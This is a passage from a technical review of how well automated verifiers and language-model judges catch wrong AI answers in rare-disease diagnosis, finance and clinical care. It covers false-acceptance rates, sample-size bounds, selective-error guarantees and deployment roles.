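The 51.4% accuracy for confirmed diagnoses may also be too high, because Chen counts a diagnosis as right if it belongs to the same small family as the true disease. Under a stricter rule, the system's overall accuracy falls from 35.3% to 25.6%. If the accuracy of confirmed diagnoses fell in proportion, it would be about 37%.

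Accuracy also varies between collections, from 43.6% on the largest, which covers metabolic diseases, to about 15% on a small one made up mostly of inflammatory diseases. If the verifier confirms more often where diagnoses are easier, part of its apparent skill comes from recognising the kind of case, and its verdicts would be less useful within a single clinic.

### Whether fixed rules could do the same job

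Chen tested whether Gemma's judgement was needed by replacing it with fixed rules that turned the program's evidence into verdicts. One rule refuted a diagnosis if the patient lacked a feature that always occurs in the disease, or if the pathway check failed and some findings were unexplained. Diagnoses it confirmed were right 52.7% of the time, slightly more often than those Gemma confirmed. But 27.5% of the diagnoses it refuted were right, compared with 12.1% of those Gemma refuted.

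That gap could partly reflect how readily each one refutes. The area under the ROC curve is a fairer comparison. The ranking model's own confidence scored 0.726 at separating right diagnoses from wrong ones. Combining it with Gemma's verdict raised this to 0.782, while the best fixed rule lowered it to 0.703. A statistical model fitted to the confidence score and all the evidence reached 0.748, which was 0.034 below the combination with Gemma's verdict (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.003 to 0.063).

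Gemma's judgement therefore adds information that these uses of the evidence don't provide. This information may come from the model's existing knowledge of the disease, because its input also includes the disease's name and a list of the patient's findings.

The model that checks the diagnosis also helped to choose it. In the medical image tests, models were more likely to accept wrong answers they had written themselves, so a different model might reject more of the wrong diagnoses, though Chen hasn't tested this.

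### The same verdict with different base error rates

Both systems search for evidence outside the model and then have a language model judge it. The figures in the cardiology column below are much less certain because they depend on the sample of 100 accepted claims. They count every refutation that wasn't a true hallucination as the rejection of a correct claim.

| | Cardiology claims | Rare-disease diagnoses |
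|---|---|---|
| Wrong before checking | 5% | 64% |
| Wrong candidates accepted | 61% | 44% |
| Correct candidates accepted | 98% | 83% |
| Wrong among those accepted | 3% | 49% |

The cardiology verifier accepts a larger share of wrong claims than CausalOdyssey's, yet the claims it accepts are far more reliable, almost entirely because fewer of the claims it checks are wrong to begin with. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is correct by about 1.6 in cardiology and 1.9 in CausalOdyssey. If only 5% of the claims CausalOdyssey's verifier checked were wrong, and its error rates stayed the same, fewer than 3% of the claims it accepted would be wrong.

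Better diagnoses might therefore improve CausalOdyssey's results more than a somewhat better verifier would. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2025) describes DeepRare, which ranked the right disease first in 57.2% of cases. Those cases were described by the same kind of codes as CausalOdyssey's, but the set of patients was different. If CausalOdyssey's verifier checked DeepRare's diagnoses with unchanged error rates, about 72% of the diagnoses it confirmed would be right. That estimate may be optimistic, because in other fields the mistakes of stronger models were harder for verifiers to catch.

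## Replacing judgement with calculation: verifying financial answers

A direct comparison with the guideline might have caught most of the known errors that the cardiology verifier accepted. Finance is a good place to test this kind of check because US companies file their accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission in XBRL, a format that labels each number with its item, company, period and unit. The filings also state which items add up to each subtotal.

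### Turning an answer into a sum

In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a model that put Texas Instruments' total current assets for fiscal 2025 at $8,946 million. Their verifier, FinVerify, used a language model to identify the figures behind the answer, and found four in the filing that add up to exactly that amount. The figures were real, their periods and units matched, and the addition was right. But the company's filed formula for total current assets includes a fifth item, inventory, worth $4,804 million. The correct total is $13,750 million, so FinVerify rejected the answer.

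FinVerify's five groups of checks cover whether the source was public by the date in question, whether the numbers appear in it, whether their periods, units and companies match, whether the arithmetic is right, and whether the formula suits the quantity requested. Fixed rules determine which checks apply. FinVerify accepts an answer only if it passes every check that applies, and rejects it if any check finds a violation. Otherwise it abstains, for example when it has the right formula but can't find one of the inputs, because a missing source doesn't prove that a number is wrong.

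Checking only the arithmetic would catch few wrong answers. Guan and colleagues had a language model sort 190 wrong answers by cause, and it attributed only two to errors of arithmetic, sign or accounting identity. In 145, the evidence was missing or wrong, or didn't support the claim. In one answer, a model wrote that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%, because it had used the wrong income table.

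A number can appear in a filing and still be the wrong answer. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra how many shares of the games company Take-Two the Point72 group of investment firms held at the end of 2022. It answered 256, which the filing gives as the holding of one member firm. The group held 2,854,645. Across three current models, 67.5% to 81.8% of the faulty claims had this kind of error, in which the digits or arithmetic match the source but the number doesn't mean what the claim says.

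### Fewer wrong answers accepted, and fewer correct ones

The hardest test used 357 multi-step financial analyses, of which 190 were wrong. Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with a language model that simply judged each answer, using Claude Haiku 4.5 for both.

| Verdict | Judge, wrong answers | Judge, correct answers | FinVerify, wrong answers | FinVerify, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
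| Accepted | 120 | 155 | 21 | 69 |
| Rejected | 69 | 12 | 135 | 65 |
| No verdict | 1 | 0 | 34 | 33 |
| Total | 190 | 167 | 190 | 167 |

With FinVerify, the share of wrong answers accepted falls from 63% to 11%, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 44% to 23%. The share of correct answers accepted also falls, from 93% to 41%. Guan and colleagues report coverage of 81.2%, which counts every answer that received a verdict, but FinVerify accepted only 25% of the answers. Someone would have to check or discard the other 267, of which 98 were correct.

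Much of the improvement seems to come from a stricter threshold. If abstentions count as rejections, both verifiers have a balanced accuracy of about 65%. If the judge had an adjustable threshold and were set to accept only 41% of correct answers, it would accept about 9% of wrong ones, assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread. This comparison is hypothetical because the judge gives only a yes or no. On the answers where FinVerify reached a verdict, its balanced accuracy is slightly higher, at 69%.

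Guan and colleagues define a rejection as a proved violation, yet 65 of the 200 answers that FinVerify rejected were labelled correct. A language model supplies the inputs to each proof, and if those are wrong, the conclusion can be wrong too. In this test, FinVerify also rejected answers that left out a required fact, and model calls determined which facts were required. That may explain some of the 65 rejections, but Guan and colleagues don't analyse them in detail.

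The test also favoured FinVerify in two ways. FinVerify's five groups of checks came from studying the same 190 wrong answers, and it could use filing tables that the judge was not given.

### With and without a filed figure

FinVerify's results on four other sets of questions depend heavily on whether it has an authoritative figure to check against. The table leaves out responses that contained no number.

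| Questions | FinVerify, wrong accepted | FinVerify, correct accepted | Judge, wrong accepted | Judge, correct accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling (filed subtotals) | 1 of 96 | 484 of 501 | 4 of 96 | 254 of 501 |
| FinanceBench (many definitions and interpretations) | 4 of 22 | 29 of 45 | 10 of 22 | 23 of 45 |
| FinQA (text and tables only) | 49 of 93 | 397 of 483 | 26 of 93 | 150 of 483 |
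| TAT-QA (text and tables only) | 43 of 54 | 501 of 541 | 15 of 54 | 203 of 541 |

On filed subtotals, FinVerify was clearly better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Both accepted few wrong answers, but the judge rejected almost half of the correct ones, so the main benefit of calculation in this test was accepting more correct answers.

These questions suit the method unusually well. The test's creators built them from formulas in the filings and removed the answer from the excerpt that the judge read. FinVerify fetched the filed data and, for 591 of the 600 answers, had a valid accounting relationship to check, which is close to having the answer key.

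On FinanceBench, FinVerify accepted four of the 22 wrong answers (18%), but with so few answers the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 40%. Some of the four may be correct. The reference answers are sentences, and each of the four values either appears in its reference sentence or follows from it. For example, one answer gave 20.0 where the reference had "approximately $20 billion". The judge accepted the same four answers. FinVerify also rejected six of the 45 correct answers and abstained on ten.

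FinVerify had no filed figures to check answers against on FinQA and TAT-QA, and it accepted 53% and 80% of the wrong answers, more than the judge did. This is probably because an answer can use the wrong item consistently, and nothing outside the passage shows that another item was needed. Guan and colleagues report that 89.0% and 92.1% of the answers FinVerify accepted were correct, compared with 83.9% and 90.9% if every numerical answer had been accepted.

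### How calculation checks go wrong

FinVerify builds on *VeriFin*, a system that Hall, Shome and Eiers released in August 2026. *VeriFin* looks up the required figures and formula independently of the proposed answer, then tests whether the answer follows from them. They tried it on six models' answers to three sets of questions. It accepted no answer that they knew to be wrong in any of the 18 combinations of model and question set.

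That is a strong result, but it doesn't show that the false acceptance rate is zero. VeriFin accepted none of Claude Haiku 4.5's 92 wrong answers to the filed-subtotal questions, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%. GPT-5.5 made only three mistakes on the same 600 questions, so its result provides very little evidence about false acceptance. Hall and colleagues also left out questions that needed only interpretation and wrote 19 of their 59 metric entries specifically for FinanceBench.

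The errors they describe mostly cost correct answers:

- Wrong period: VeriFin checked a correct answer for fiscal 2025 against figures for fiscal 2026.
- Wrong quantity: it treated the net value of property and equipment as the gross value, then made an unnecessary adjustment for depreciation.
- Wrong sign: it handled positive and negative amounts inconsistently.

In each case, VeriFin solved a different problem from the one in the question, so its result didn't match the correct answer. A wrong answer would pass only if its mistake happened to match the one in the check, which should be rare when the two mistakes are unrelated. This could be more common if the same model wrote the answer and set up the check, since it might pick the wrong year both times, but Hall and colleagues didn't test this.

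The number of correct answers VeriFin rejects varies widely by model. On the filed-subtotal questions, it accepted 560 of GPT-5.5's correct answers and rejected 37. For the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B, it accepted 35 and rejected 73. Hall and colleagues note that some rejections reflect differences between the marking criteria and the check, but they don't say how many.

Rounding creates another difficulty, because a tolerance loose enough to accept reasonable approximations can also let small but important errors through. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) combined a trained language model with recalculation and allowed calculated values to differ by up to 0.5%. The system caught about 90% of false claims overall, but only 71.4% when the wrong value was within 5% of the true one. Hedged wording such as "approximately" accounted for 52% of its false alarms.

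### Which parts of a clinical answer a program can check

The finance results suggest that calculation works when a program can identify the right quantity and find an authoritative value or formula for it. In medicine, the obvious candidates for this approach are dose limits, unit conversions, risk scores and numerical thresholds in guidelines. The clinical systems described here are not direct equivalents of FinVerify, so any claim about how well its results would carry over to medicine is an inference.

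Hospitals already check doses this way. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes software for children's prescriptions that raises an alert when a dose falls outside set limits. To override the alert, the prescriber must type the exact dose again. The designers tried to keep alerts rare because too many alerts are as ineffective as none. If a clinical verifier rejected 39% of correct answers, as FinVerify did on the multi-step test, clinicians would probably soon ignore it.

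Order-entry software receives the drug and dose in separate fields, but patients' questions are much less structured. For *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 230 questions about two common painkillers, acetaminophen (paracetamol) and ibuprofen. Eight language models approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the product labels prohibit. One model approved a single 2,000 mg dose of acetaminophen because it checked the daily limit but not the single-dose limit.

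A program with the label rules built in did no better. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions and got 13 of those right. It used simple text patterns to find the drug, dose and time, so it might do much better if a language model extracted these details. Some questions can't be answered without more information, such as one from a person who asked about taking another 500 mg without saying when they had taken the first. A verifier should abstain on these questions. Giving the models the label facts raised the accuracy of all eight but made six of them worse at recognising missing information.

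Even when a program does the calculation, a model can give it the wrong inputs. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had one model write programs for 55 medical calculators and another extract the inputs from patients' notes. The system got 86.73% of 1,100 cases right. Of the 146 errors, 80 came from extracting the inputs. In one, the model didn't infer high cholesterol from a prescription for atorvastatin, so the heart-risk score came out as 4 instead of 5.

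The other 66 errors came after the model had extracted the inputs correctly. One program checked for "cortisone" before checking for "hydrocortisone", found it inside the longer name and converted the wrong steroid. It gave 4.89 mg of dexamethasone instead of 6.029 mg. This system calculates answers and doesn't verify them, but a verifier built the same way would probably make the same mistake and reject a correct dose.

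Someone must also choose the formula. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) points out that common medical scores exist in several versions, such as the 2009 and 2021 equations for kidney function. The arithmetic can be correct even when the version is wrong, just as a financial ratio can be calculated correctly with the wrong denominator.

It is harder to calculate whether a guideline applies to a particular patient. In *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints*, Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026) turn guideline conditions into rules that a program can run, including values, units and timing. When a condition can't be expressed faithfully as a rule, they keep it as text for a language model to judge. Models also decide whether a matching guideline suits the patient. These judgements can't be checked by recomputing a figure from a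 filing, and the same is probably true of most of the legal questions that Lee and colleagues used.

Rules can also confirm where a statement came from without showing that it is true. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents that wrote entries in simulated radiology records. Fixed rules checked, among other things, whether cited sources existed and were current. With these rules, the share of runs with a serious error fell from 19.4% to 16.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 36% of the actions the rules blocked were wrong. Adding a language model as a second check lowered the share to 13.2%. Many of the remaining errors came from plausible but misleading documents, such as a letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

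A verifier needs a rule for cases that a calculation can't settle. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a diabetes screening system that combines fixed checks with a language model's judgement of whether guidelines support a claim. In a small test, the model missed four of 20 unsupported claims. For three of them it had answered "uncertain", which the system counted as a pass. Treating "uncertain" as an abstention, as FinVerify does with unresolved checks, would have cut the misses to one, but it might also have sent some well-supported claims to a person.

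## Proving a limit on false acceptance with few expert labels

A test on answers known to be wrong can put an upper limit on a verifier's false acceptance rate. If the true rate is *F*, the chance that the verifier rejects all of *n* independently chosen wrong answers is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. With *F* at 5%, it would reject 59 out of 59 slightly less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ = 0.049). So if a verifier accepts none of 59 wrong answers, its false acceptance rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. The general formula is

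*n* ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − *F*)

Showing with 95% confidence that a verifier accepts fewer than 1% of wrong answers takes a sample of 299 wrong answers, if the verifier accepts none of them. For a 5% limit, the sample needs 93 wrong answers if the verifier accepts one of them, and 124 if it accepts two.

Even a verifier whose true rate of false acceptance is 1% would pass the test, by rejecting all 59 wrong answers, only 55% of the time. Most of the verifiers described so far would fail. One that accepted 18 of the 59 could have a true rate as high as 42%.

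Finding the wrong answers often takes the most expert time. If 5% of a model's answers are wrong, experts have to mark about 1,180 answers to find 59 wrong ones, and nearly 6,000 to find 299. Planting errors takes much less work, but the limit then holds only for planted errors. The verifier in EVIGEN did much worse on natural errors than on planted ones. The limit also may not hold if the answering model changes, because stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch.

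The sample should therefore contain mistakes that the clinic's model made on the clinic's questions, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Each mistake should come from a different patient or question, because a verifier that accepts one wrong answer will probably accept similar ones. Experts also need to choose which answers to mark without seeing the verifier's verdicts, because they would find no false acceptances if they marked only rejected answers.

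### Estimating an error rate from a rejection rate

Once a hospital knows both of a verifier's error rates, it can estimate how many new answers are wrong without marking them. The verifier's rejections consist of the wrong answers it catches and the correct answers it rejects by mistake. If *p* is the share of answers that are wrong, the rejection rate is *R* = *p*(1 − FAR) + (1 − *p*)FRR, where FAR and FRR are the false acceptance and false rejection rates. Solving for *p* gives

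*p* = (*R* − FRR) / (1 − FAR − FRR)

The verifier in the first worked example accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. If it rejects 13% of a new batch, the estimated error rate is (0.13 − 0.10) / 0.60, or 5%. Using the rejection rate as the error rate would more than double that estimate.

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade answers.

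The denominator is the Youden index. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) has to assume that it isn't zero, which would mean the verifier rejects right and wrong answers equally often. The estimate becomes unreliable well before the index reaches zero, because the variance of the estimate grows with 1 over the square of the index, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. The models that checked their own answers about medical images rejected 29% of wrong answers and 19% of correct ones, so their index is only 0.10. If such a model rejected 25% of a batch, the formula would estimate that 60% of the answers were wrong. If the model actually rejected 22% of correct answers instead of 19%, the estimate would be 43%.

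The formula also fails when the verifier's error rates were measured on a different model's answers. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using one set of rates for two models can reverse which one looks better. Suppose a hospital measures a false acceptance rate of 32% on a weaker model's answers, then upgrades to a stronger model whose wrong answers the verifier accepts 83% of the time. If 15% of the new answers are wrong and the verifier rejects 5% of correct answers from either model, the formula, still using the 32% rate, will estimate that only about 3% are wrong.

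### When the answer key is wrong

All of these calculations treat the answer key as correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the key marks those 50 as wrong along with 19 (2%) of the 950 correct ones. A verifier that rejects every wrong answer and accepts 90% of the correct ones will then accept about 17 of the 69 answers marked wrong. Its false acceptance rate will appear to be about 25%, when the true rate is zero. The distortion grows as wrong answers become rarer.

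Mistakes in the other direction, where the key marks a wrong answer as correct, are more dangerous because they remove that answer from the test. If the key and the verifier are wrong in the same way, the removed answers are the ones the verifier would have accepted, so the measured false acceptance rate comes out too low. This is especially likely when a language model writes the key, since models often make the same mistakes.

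Experts should review every apparent false acceptance and a random sample of the accepted answers that the key marks as correct. Reviewing only the apparent false acceptances can lower the measured rate but never raise it, because this catches correct answers that the key marks as wrong but misses wrong answers that the key marks as correct.

Experts will still disagree about some answers. If they disagree as much as the physicians who reviewed MedPRMBench, proving a 1% limit on false acceptance would depend largely on whose labels counted. A hospital could test only on answers that two physicians both call wrong, but this would leave out many of the difficult cases.

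### A guarantee for the answers that get through

Clinicians who see only accepted answers care more about the selective error, the share of those answers that are wrong. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) examined what statistical guarantees on this share can achieve when labels are scarce. The study used seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters and about 37,000 graded reasoning chains. Its main results come from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that a program can grade. GSM8K stands in for fields where an expert must provide every label.

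Five signals scored each chain. One used the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, two decoded its internal states into words, one measured features of the written sentences, and one was a probe of the internal states.

The standard method turns a signal into an acceptance rule as follows:

1. Rank the labelled answers by score and fix up to 20 possible cut-offs by the number of answers above them.
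2. For each cut-off, count the wrong answers above it and calculate the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with that count. This is the Clopper–Pearson limit, which comes from the binomial distribution.
3. Use the most lenient cut-off whose limit is no higher than the target. If there is none, accept nothing.

Balaji uses "certificate" to mean a cut-off that passes. The method guarantees that the chance of drawing a labelled sample that leads it to pick a cut-off with a true selective error above the target is at most 10%. It tries 20 cut-offs, so it allots each one a twentieth of that 10%, or 0.5%.

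The smallest sample that can pass follows from the same reasoning as the 59 wrong answers. If all *m* answers above a cut-off are correct, the limit meets a target of α only when (1 − α)ᵐ is at most 0.005, so *m* must be at least 51 for a 10% target and 104 for a 5% target. Experts have to label more answers than this because *m* counts only accepted ones. If 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, a 10% target requires about 195 accepted answers.

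Balaji had 67 to 158 labelled problems per model for setting the cut-off, so for four of the seven models the method could not have certified a 5% target even if every answer had been correct. A looser target may be worthless, since accepting every answer meets any target above the base error rate. With the target at three quarters of each model's base error rate, the method certified it in only 10% of random splits of the data and accepted 5% of answers on average.

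### Valid guarantees that are mostly wrong when issued

A method that accepts nothing satisfies the guarantee. If a method issues certificates for only 20% of samples, up to half of the certificates can be wrong without breaking a 10% allowance. If it issues them for 10% of samples or fewer, they can all be wrong. Balaji gives the extreme example of a procedure that ignores the data and, one time in ten, accepts every answer, but otherwise accepts none. This procedure satisfies the guarantee, yet all its certificates are wrong whenever the base error rate is above the target.

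To see how often this happens with the standard method, Balaji simulated scores with a known error rate and drew 20,000 labelled samples for each setting.

| Base error rate | Area under ROC curve | Labelled problems | Target | Certificates issued | Wrong among those issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 12% | 56% of samples | 0.3% |
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 12% | 11% | 2% |
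| 9% | 0.66 | 153 | 7% | 2% | 15% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 8% | 0.5% | 52% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 11% | 0.4% | 69% |

In every row, fewer than 0.3% of all samples led to a wrong certificate, far below the permitted 10%. But in the last two rows, more than half of the certificates the method issued were wrong.

For most of the wrong certificates, the true error was only slightly above the target, typically by 4% to 12% of the target. With a target of 8%, for example, the true error might be 9%. Certificates were also very rare in those settings, but a developer who kept drawing new samples until one appeared would get a wrong one more often than not. Balaji recommends reporting how often a method issues certificates alongside its coverage, the share of answers it accepts.

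### Getting more from the same labels

Much of the difficulty comes from dividing the 10% allowance among 20 cut-offs. Balaji avoids this by fixing the cut-offs from separate training data before looking at the new labels. The improved method starts at a cut-off that should accept enough answers to pass, then tests more lenient ones in order and stops at the first failure. It can approve a cut-off whose true error is too high only if it passes the first such cut-off in the sequence. Because that is a single test, it can use the full 10% allowance and still keep the chance of a wrong approval to at most 10%.

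The new method accepted more answers for all 21 combinations of model and signal that Balaji compared. With the target at three quarters of the base error rate, the average share of answers accepted rose from 5% to 16%, and the share of splits with a certificate rose from 10% to 28%. In simulations where the method issued certificates for at least 40% of samples, 6% to 11% of the certificates were wrong. In the two settings where it issued them less often, about one in six was wrong.

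Better discrimination between right and wrong answers helps more than extra labels. In a simulation with a 16% base error rate and a 12% target, a verifier with an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 could cover half the answers with about 500 labelled problems, but with an area of 0.66, 3,000 weren't enough. A developer can run such a simulation before paying for labels, and Balaji found that it ranked the real cases fairly well by their likelihood of getting a certificate.

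### When the task or the selection changes

Balaji then applied the scores and cut-offs from school mathematics, unchanged, to the same models' answers about science, common sense and logic. The target was the base error rate on the mathematics problems, the most lenient target that is still meaningful. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded it in 40 of the 45 settings where the new task was harder than the mathematics, and in none of the 27 where it was easier.

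For example, Qwen2.5-7B got about 22% of the mathematics problems and 41% of the logic problems wrong. Among the accepted answers to the logic problems, 40% to 45% were wrong, depending on the signal.

On a harder task, a guarantee on selective error would fail even if the verifier worked as well as before, while a limit on the false acceptance rate would still hold. Here, though, the verifiers had also largely stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The error rate among accepted answers was typically 94% of the rate among all answers, so a limit on false acceptance measured on mathematics would probably have failed too.

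Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers causes a similar problem. When Balaji used the probe to pick the best of 32 answers from Qwen3-4B, the error among accepted answers rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target. Even so, fewer than 10% of splits exceeded the target, but only because most splits accepted no answers. Setting the cut-off on answers that had gone through the same selection restored the guarantee, but in three of the four main cases it also cut coverage to 0.5% or less.

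### What carries over to medicine

The same sample sizes apply in medicine because they depend only on counts of right and wrong answers, but the coverage figures do not, because they depend on how well a particular signal separates the two. Results on medical exam questions give some idea of the coverage to expect in medicine.

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, had two models answer multiple-choice medical questions and accepted answers based on the models' own uncertainty, aiming for a 15% error rate among accepted answers. When they chose the most lenient threshold that met this target on the labelled questions, the error rate on new questions exceeded the target in 65% to 72% of random splits. When they used the Clopper–Pearson limit instead, it exceeded the target in 1% to 2% of splits, but the share of answers accepted fell from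 about 64% to 51%.

Lin and Dong's own method accepts more answers than the Clopper–Pearson limit allows, but its guarantee holds only as the number of labels grows without bound. It missed the target in 20% of splits with 100 labels and in 8% with 1,500. For a 5% target, it found no usable threshold in 22% of splits and accepted about a tenth of answers on average.

Hospitals may also keep updating a model after installing it, which breaks the assumption that new answers resemble the labelled ones. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) designed a method for this case that re-evaluates its threshold after every answer. They tested it on four sets of medical questions with a target of 20%.

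| Questions | Wrong before checking | Share released | Wrong among those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 31.5% | 39.4% | 11.4% |
| PubMedQA | 23.9% | 63.5% | 15.1% |
| MedNLI | 21.0% | 28.9% | 6.7% |
| HEAD-QA | 26.0% | 62.2% | 16.2% |

A standard method released no answers on three of the four sets and 4.9% of answers on MedNLI. The new method is clearly more useful, but a 20% error rate would be far too high for most clinical purposes. On MedNLI, the new method withheld 71% of answers to meet a target only one percentage point below the base error rate.

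Khosravi and Huo also ran 16 tests with the questions in deliberately unfavourable orders, 12 on MedQA and four on mathematics. Their method never exceeded the target, but this was partly because it abstained, releasing no answers in nine of the tests.

The guarantee covers only errors that an automatic checker catches. In the paper's hospital example, the checker applies rules on doses, contraindications and guideline citations. A dangerous answer that the checker misses can reach the patient without violating the guarantee.

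### Searching before abstaining

A verifier may be able to settle some cases it would otherwise abstain on by looking for evidence. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) have a model first judge an answer from memory. If its uncertainty is above a threshold, it searches the web, reads the top three results and judges again. If its uncertainty is then above a second threshold, it abstains. They set both thresholds with labelled questions, aiming to limit the share of verdicts that are wrong.

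The table shows coverage (the share of answers that get a verdict) when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers to two sets of general-knowledge questions.

| Questions and target | From memory only | With search | With search, fully corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 10% | 28% | 63% | 1% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| HotpotQA, 10% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| HotpotQA, 20% | 5% | 74% | 30% |

Search helps a lot, especially on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. But the figures in the middle column come from choosing the best of many pairs of thresholds without correcting for the number tried, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover them. The figures in the last column include this correction. Badshah and colleagues point out that their correction is very cautious and that the coverage that can be guaranteed lies between the two columns. In their tests, the average share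 of wrong verdicts stayed below the target even without the correction. It also stayed below the target when they repeated the searches three months later, although many of the web pages had changed.

The guarantee covers the combined rate of false acceptances and false rejections, which is a serious limitation for medicine. If 90% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer meets a 10% error target while accepting all the wrong ones. Limiting false acceptance would require a separate test on wrong answers, like the test that used 59 of them.

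The result also depends on how the answers are marked. Badshah and colleagues mostly used another language model to compare each answer with a reference. With Qwen3-14B as the judge and a 15% target, coverage on one set of questions was 56% with this method. It was zero when answers were marked by exact wording, which makes the judge look less accurate than it is.

### Targets that no method can reach

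Some targets are impossible without withholding many answers, however good the verifier is. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. If a share μ of answers is wrong and the target α is lower, the system has to withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. This assumes a perfect verifier that withholds only wrong answers. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the target is 5%, it must withhold 158, which leaves 42 wrong answers among 842. For CausalOdyssey, where 64% of the diagnoses were wrong before checking, a 5% target would mean withholding at least 62% of them. A real verifier also withholds correct answers, so it has to withhold more in total. A hospital can work out this minimum from a small labelled sample before it spends anything on setting a threshold.

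Kotte tried several methods on six models and eight sets of questions and extraction tasks, with targets from 5% to 20%. The most successful method could guarantee the target in only 80 of 716 configurations, mostly because the models made too many mistakes.

Thresholds also usually failed when moved to a new dataset. The error rate among released answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers, and a method that adjusted its threshold as results came in failed just as often. At least 40% of the answers in each new dataset were wrong, so meeting the target required withholding at least a third of them.

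A monitor that learned the correct label for every answer, including the withheld ones, met the target in all 16 transfers. Kotte proves that the labels for withheld answers are necessary. If conditions can change in any way and a system learns only whether its released answers were right, no method can guarantee the target and still release answers. A hospital that wanted such a guarantee would have to pay experts to mark answers that the system had withheld from clinicians.

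## Using a verifier in clinical care

Whether a false acceptance rate is tolerable or dangerous in a clinic depends on what happens to an answer after the verifier accepts it. A verifier could release answers to patients without anyone checking them first, choose which answers a clinician reads, or give a second opinion on a decision a clinician has already made.

| Role | Verifier accepts a wrong answer | Verifier rejects a correct answer |
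|---|---|---|
| Releasing answers | It reaches the patient unread | The patient gets no answer or waits for a person |
| Choosing what a clinician reads | It goes through unread | The clinician reads it needlessly |
| Second opinion | The clinician's mistake stands, perhaps with more confidence behind it | The clinician spends time on a false alarm |

A false acceptance is about equally dangerous whether the verifier releases answers or chooses which ones a clinician reads, because in both cases no clinician checks the accepted answers. When the verifier only gives a second opinion to a clinician who reads every answer, a false acceptance leaves the patient no worse off than having no verifier, unless it makes the clinician less careful.

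There seems to be no published case of a verifier model acting as the only check on clinical answers that go to patients. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) reviews model judges in healthcare and concludes that they should support human oversight, not replace it.

### How sure a verifier should be before it accepts

Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being correct. Accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*FA, where *C*FA is the cost of accepting a wrong answer. Rejecting it has an expected cost of *pC*FR, where *C*FR is the cost of rejecting a correct one, such as a needless review. Accepting is cheaper when

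*p* > *C*FA / (*C*FA + *C*FR)

If accepting a wrong answer is 50 times as bad as sending a correct one for review, the verifier should accept only answers that are more than 98% likely to be correct (50/51). The threshold is 91% if it is ten times as bad and 99.9% if it is 1,000 times as bad. A clinic could therefore accept an answer about acne cream on much weaker evidence than one about a chemotherapy dose.

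The rule works only if the verifier's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 98% of the answers with a score of 0.98 are correct. If the verifier is overconfident and only 90% of them are correct, accepting 100 such answers lets through ten wrong ones. Those ten do as much harm as 500 needless reviews, whereas reviewing all 100 answers would have led to only 90 needless reviews.

Med-TIV's scores, for example, may not be calibrated, because its training rewarded only the verdict. A clinic could check calibration near a 98% threshold by labelling answers that score just above it. By the same reasoning as the test with 59 wrong answers, it would need 149 labelled answers, all of them correct, to show that fewer than 2% of such answers are wrong.

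A verifier that writes only "accept" or "reject" gives no score to compare with the 98% threshold, so 98% of the answers it accepts have to be correct. Acceptance by the verifier in the first worked example triples the odds that an answer is correct, so about 94% of the answers would have to be correct before the check. For the trained GPT-4o in the MedVAL study, whose acceptance multiplies the odds by about nine, the figure is 85%. For the models that checked their own answers about medical images, it is about 98%, so the check is almost pointless.

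In the audit of letters to German cancer patients, the best judge flagged roughly 280 of 710 sections and missed about nine of the 88 wrong ones. Clinicians who read only the flagged sections would skip about 430, including those nine. If one missed error is as bad as 50 needless reviews, the nine errors are as bad as 450, while reading the skipped sections would add about 421. Reading everything is therefore slightly better, although a few errors more or fewer would change the result.

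### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then work for a year under supervision. Penda's tool, AI Consult, gives these officers a second opinion. The officer writes the candidate answer, and the model checks it.

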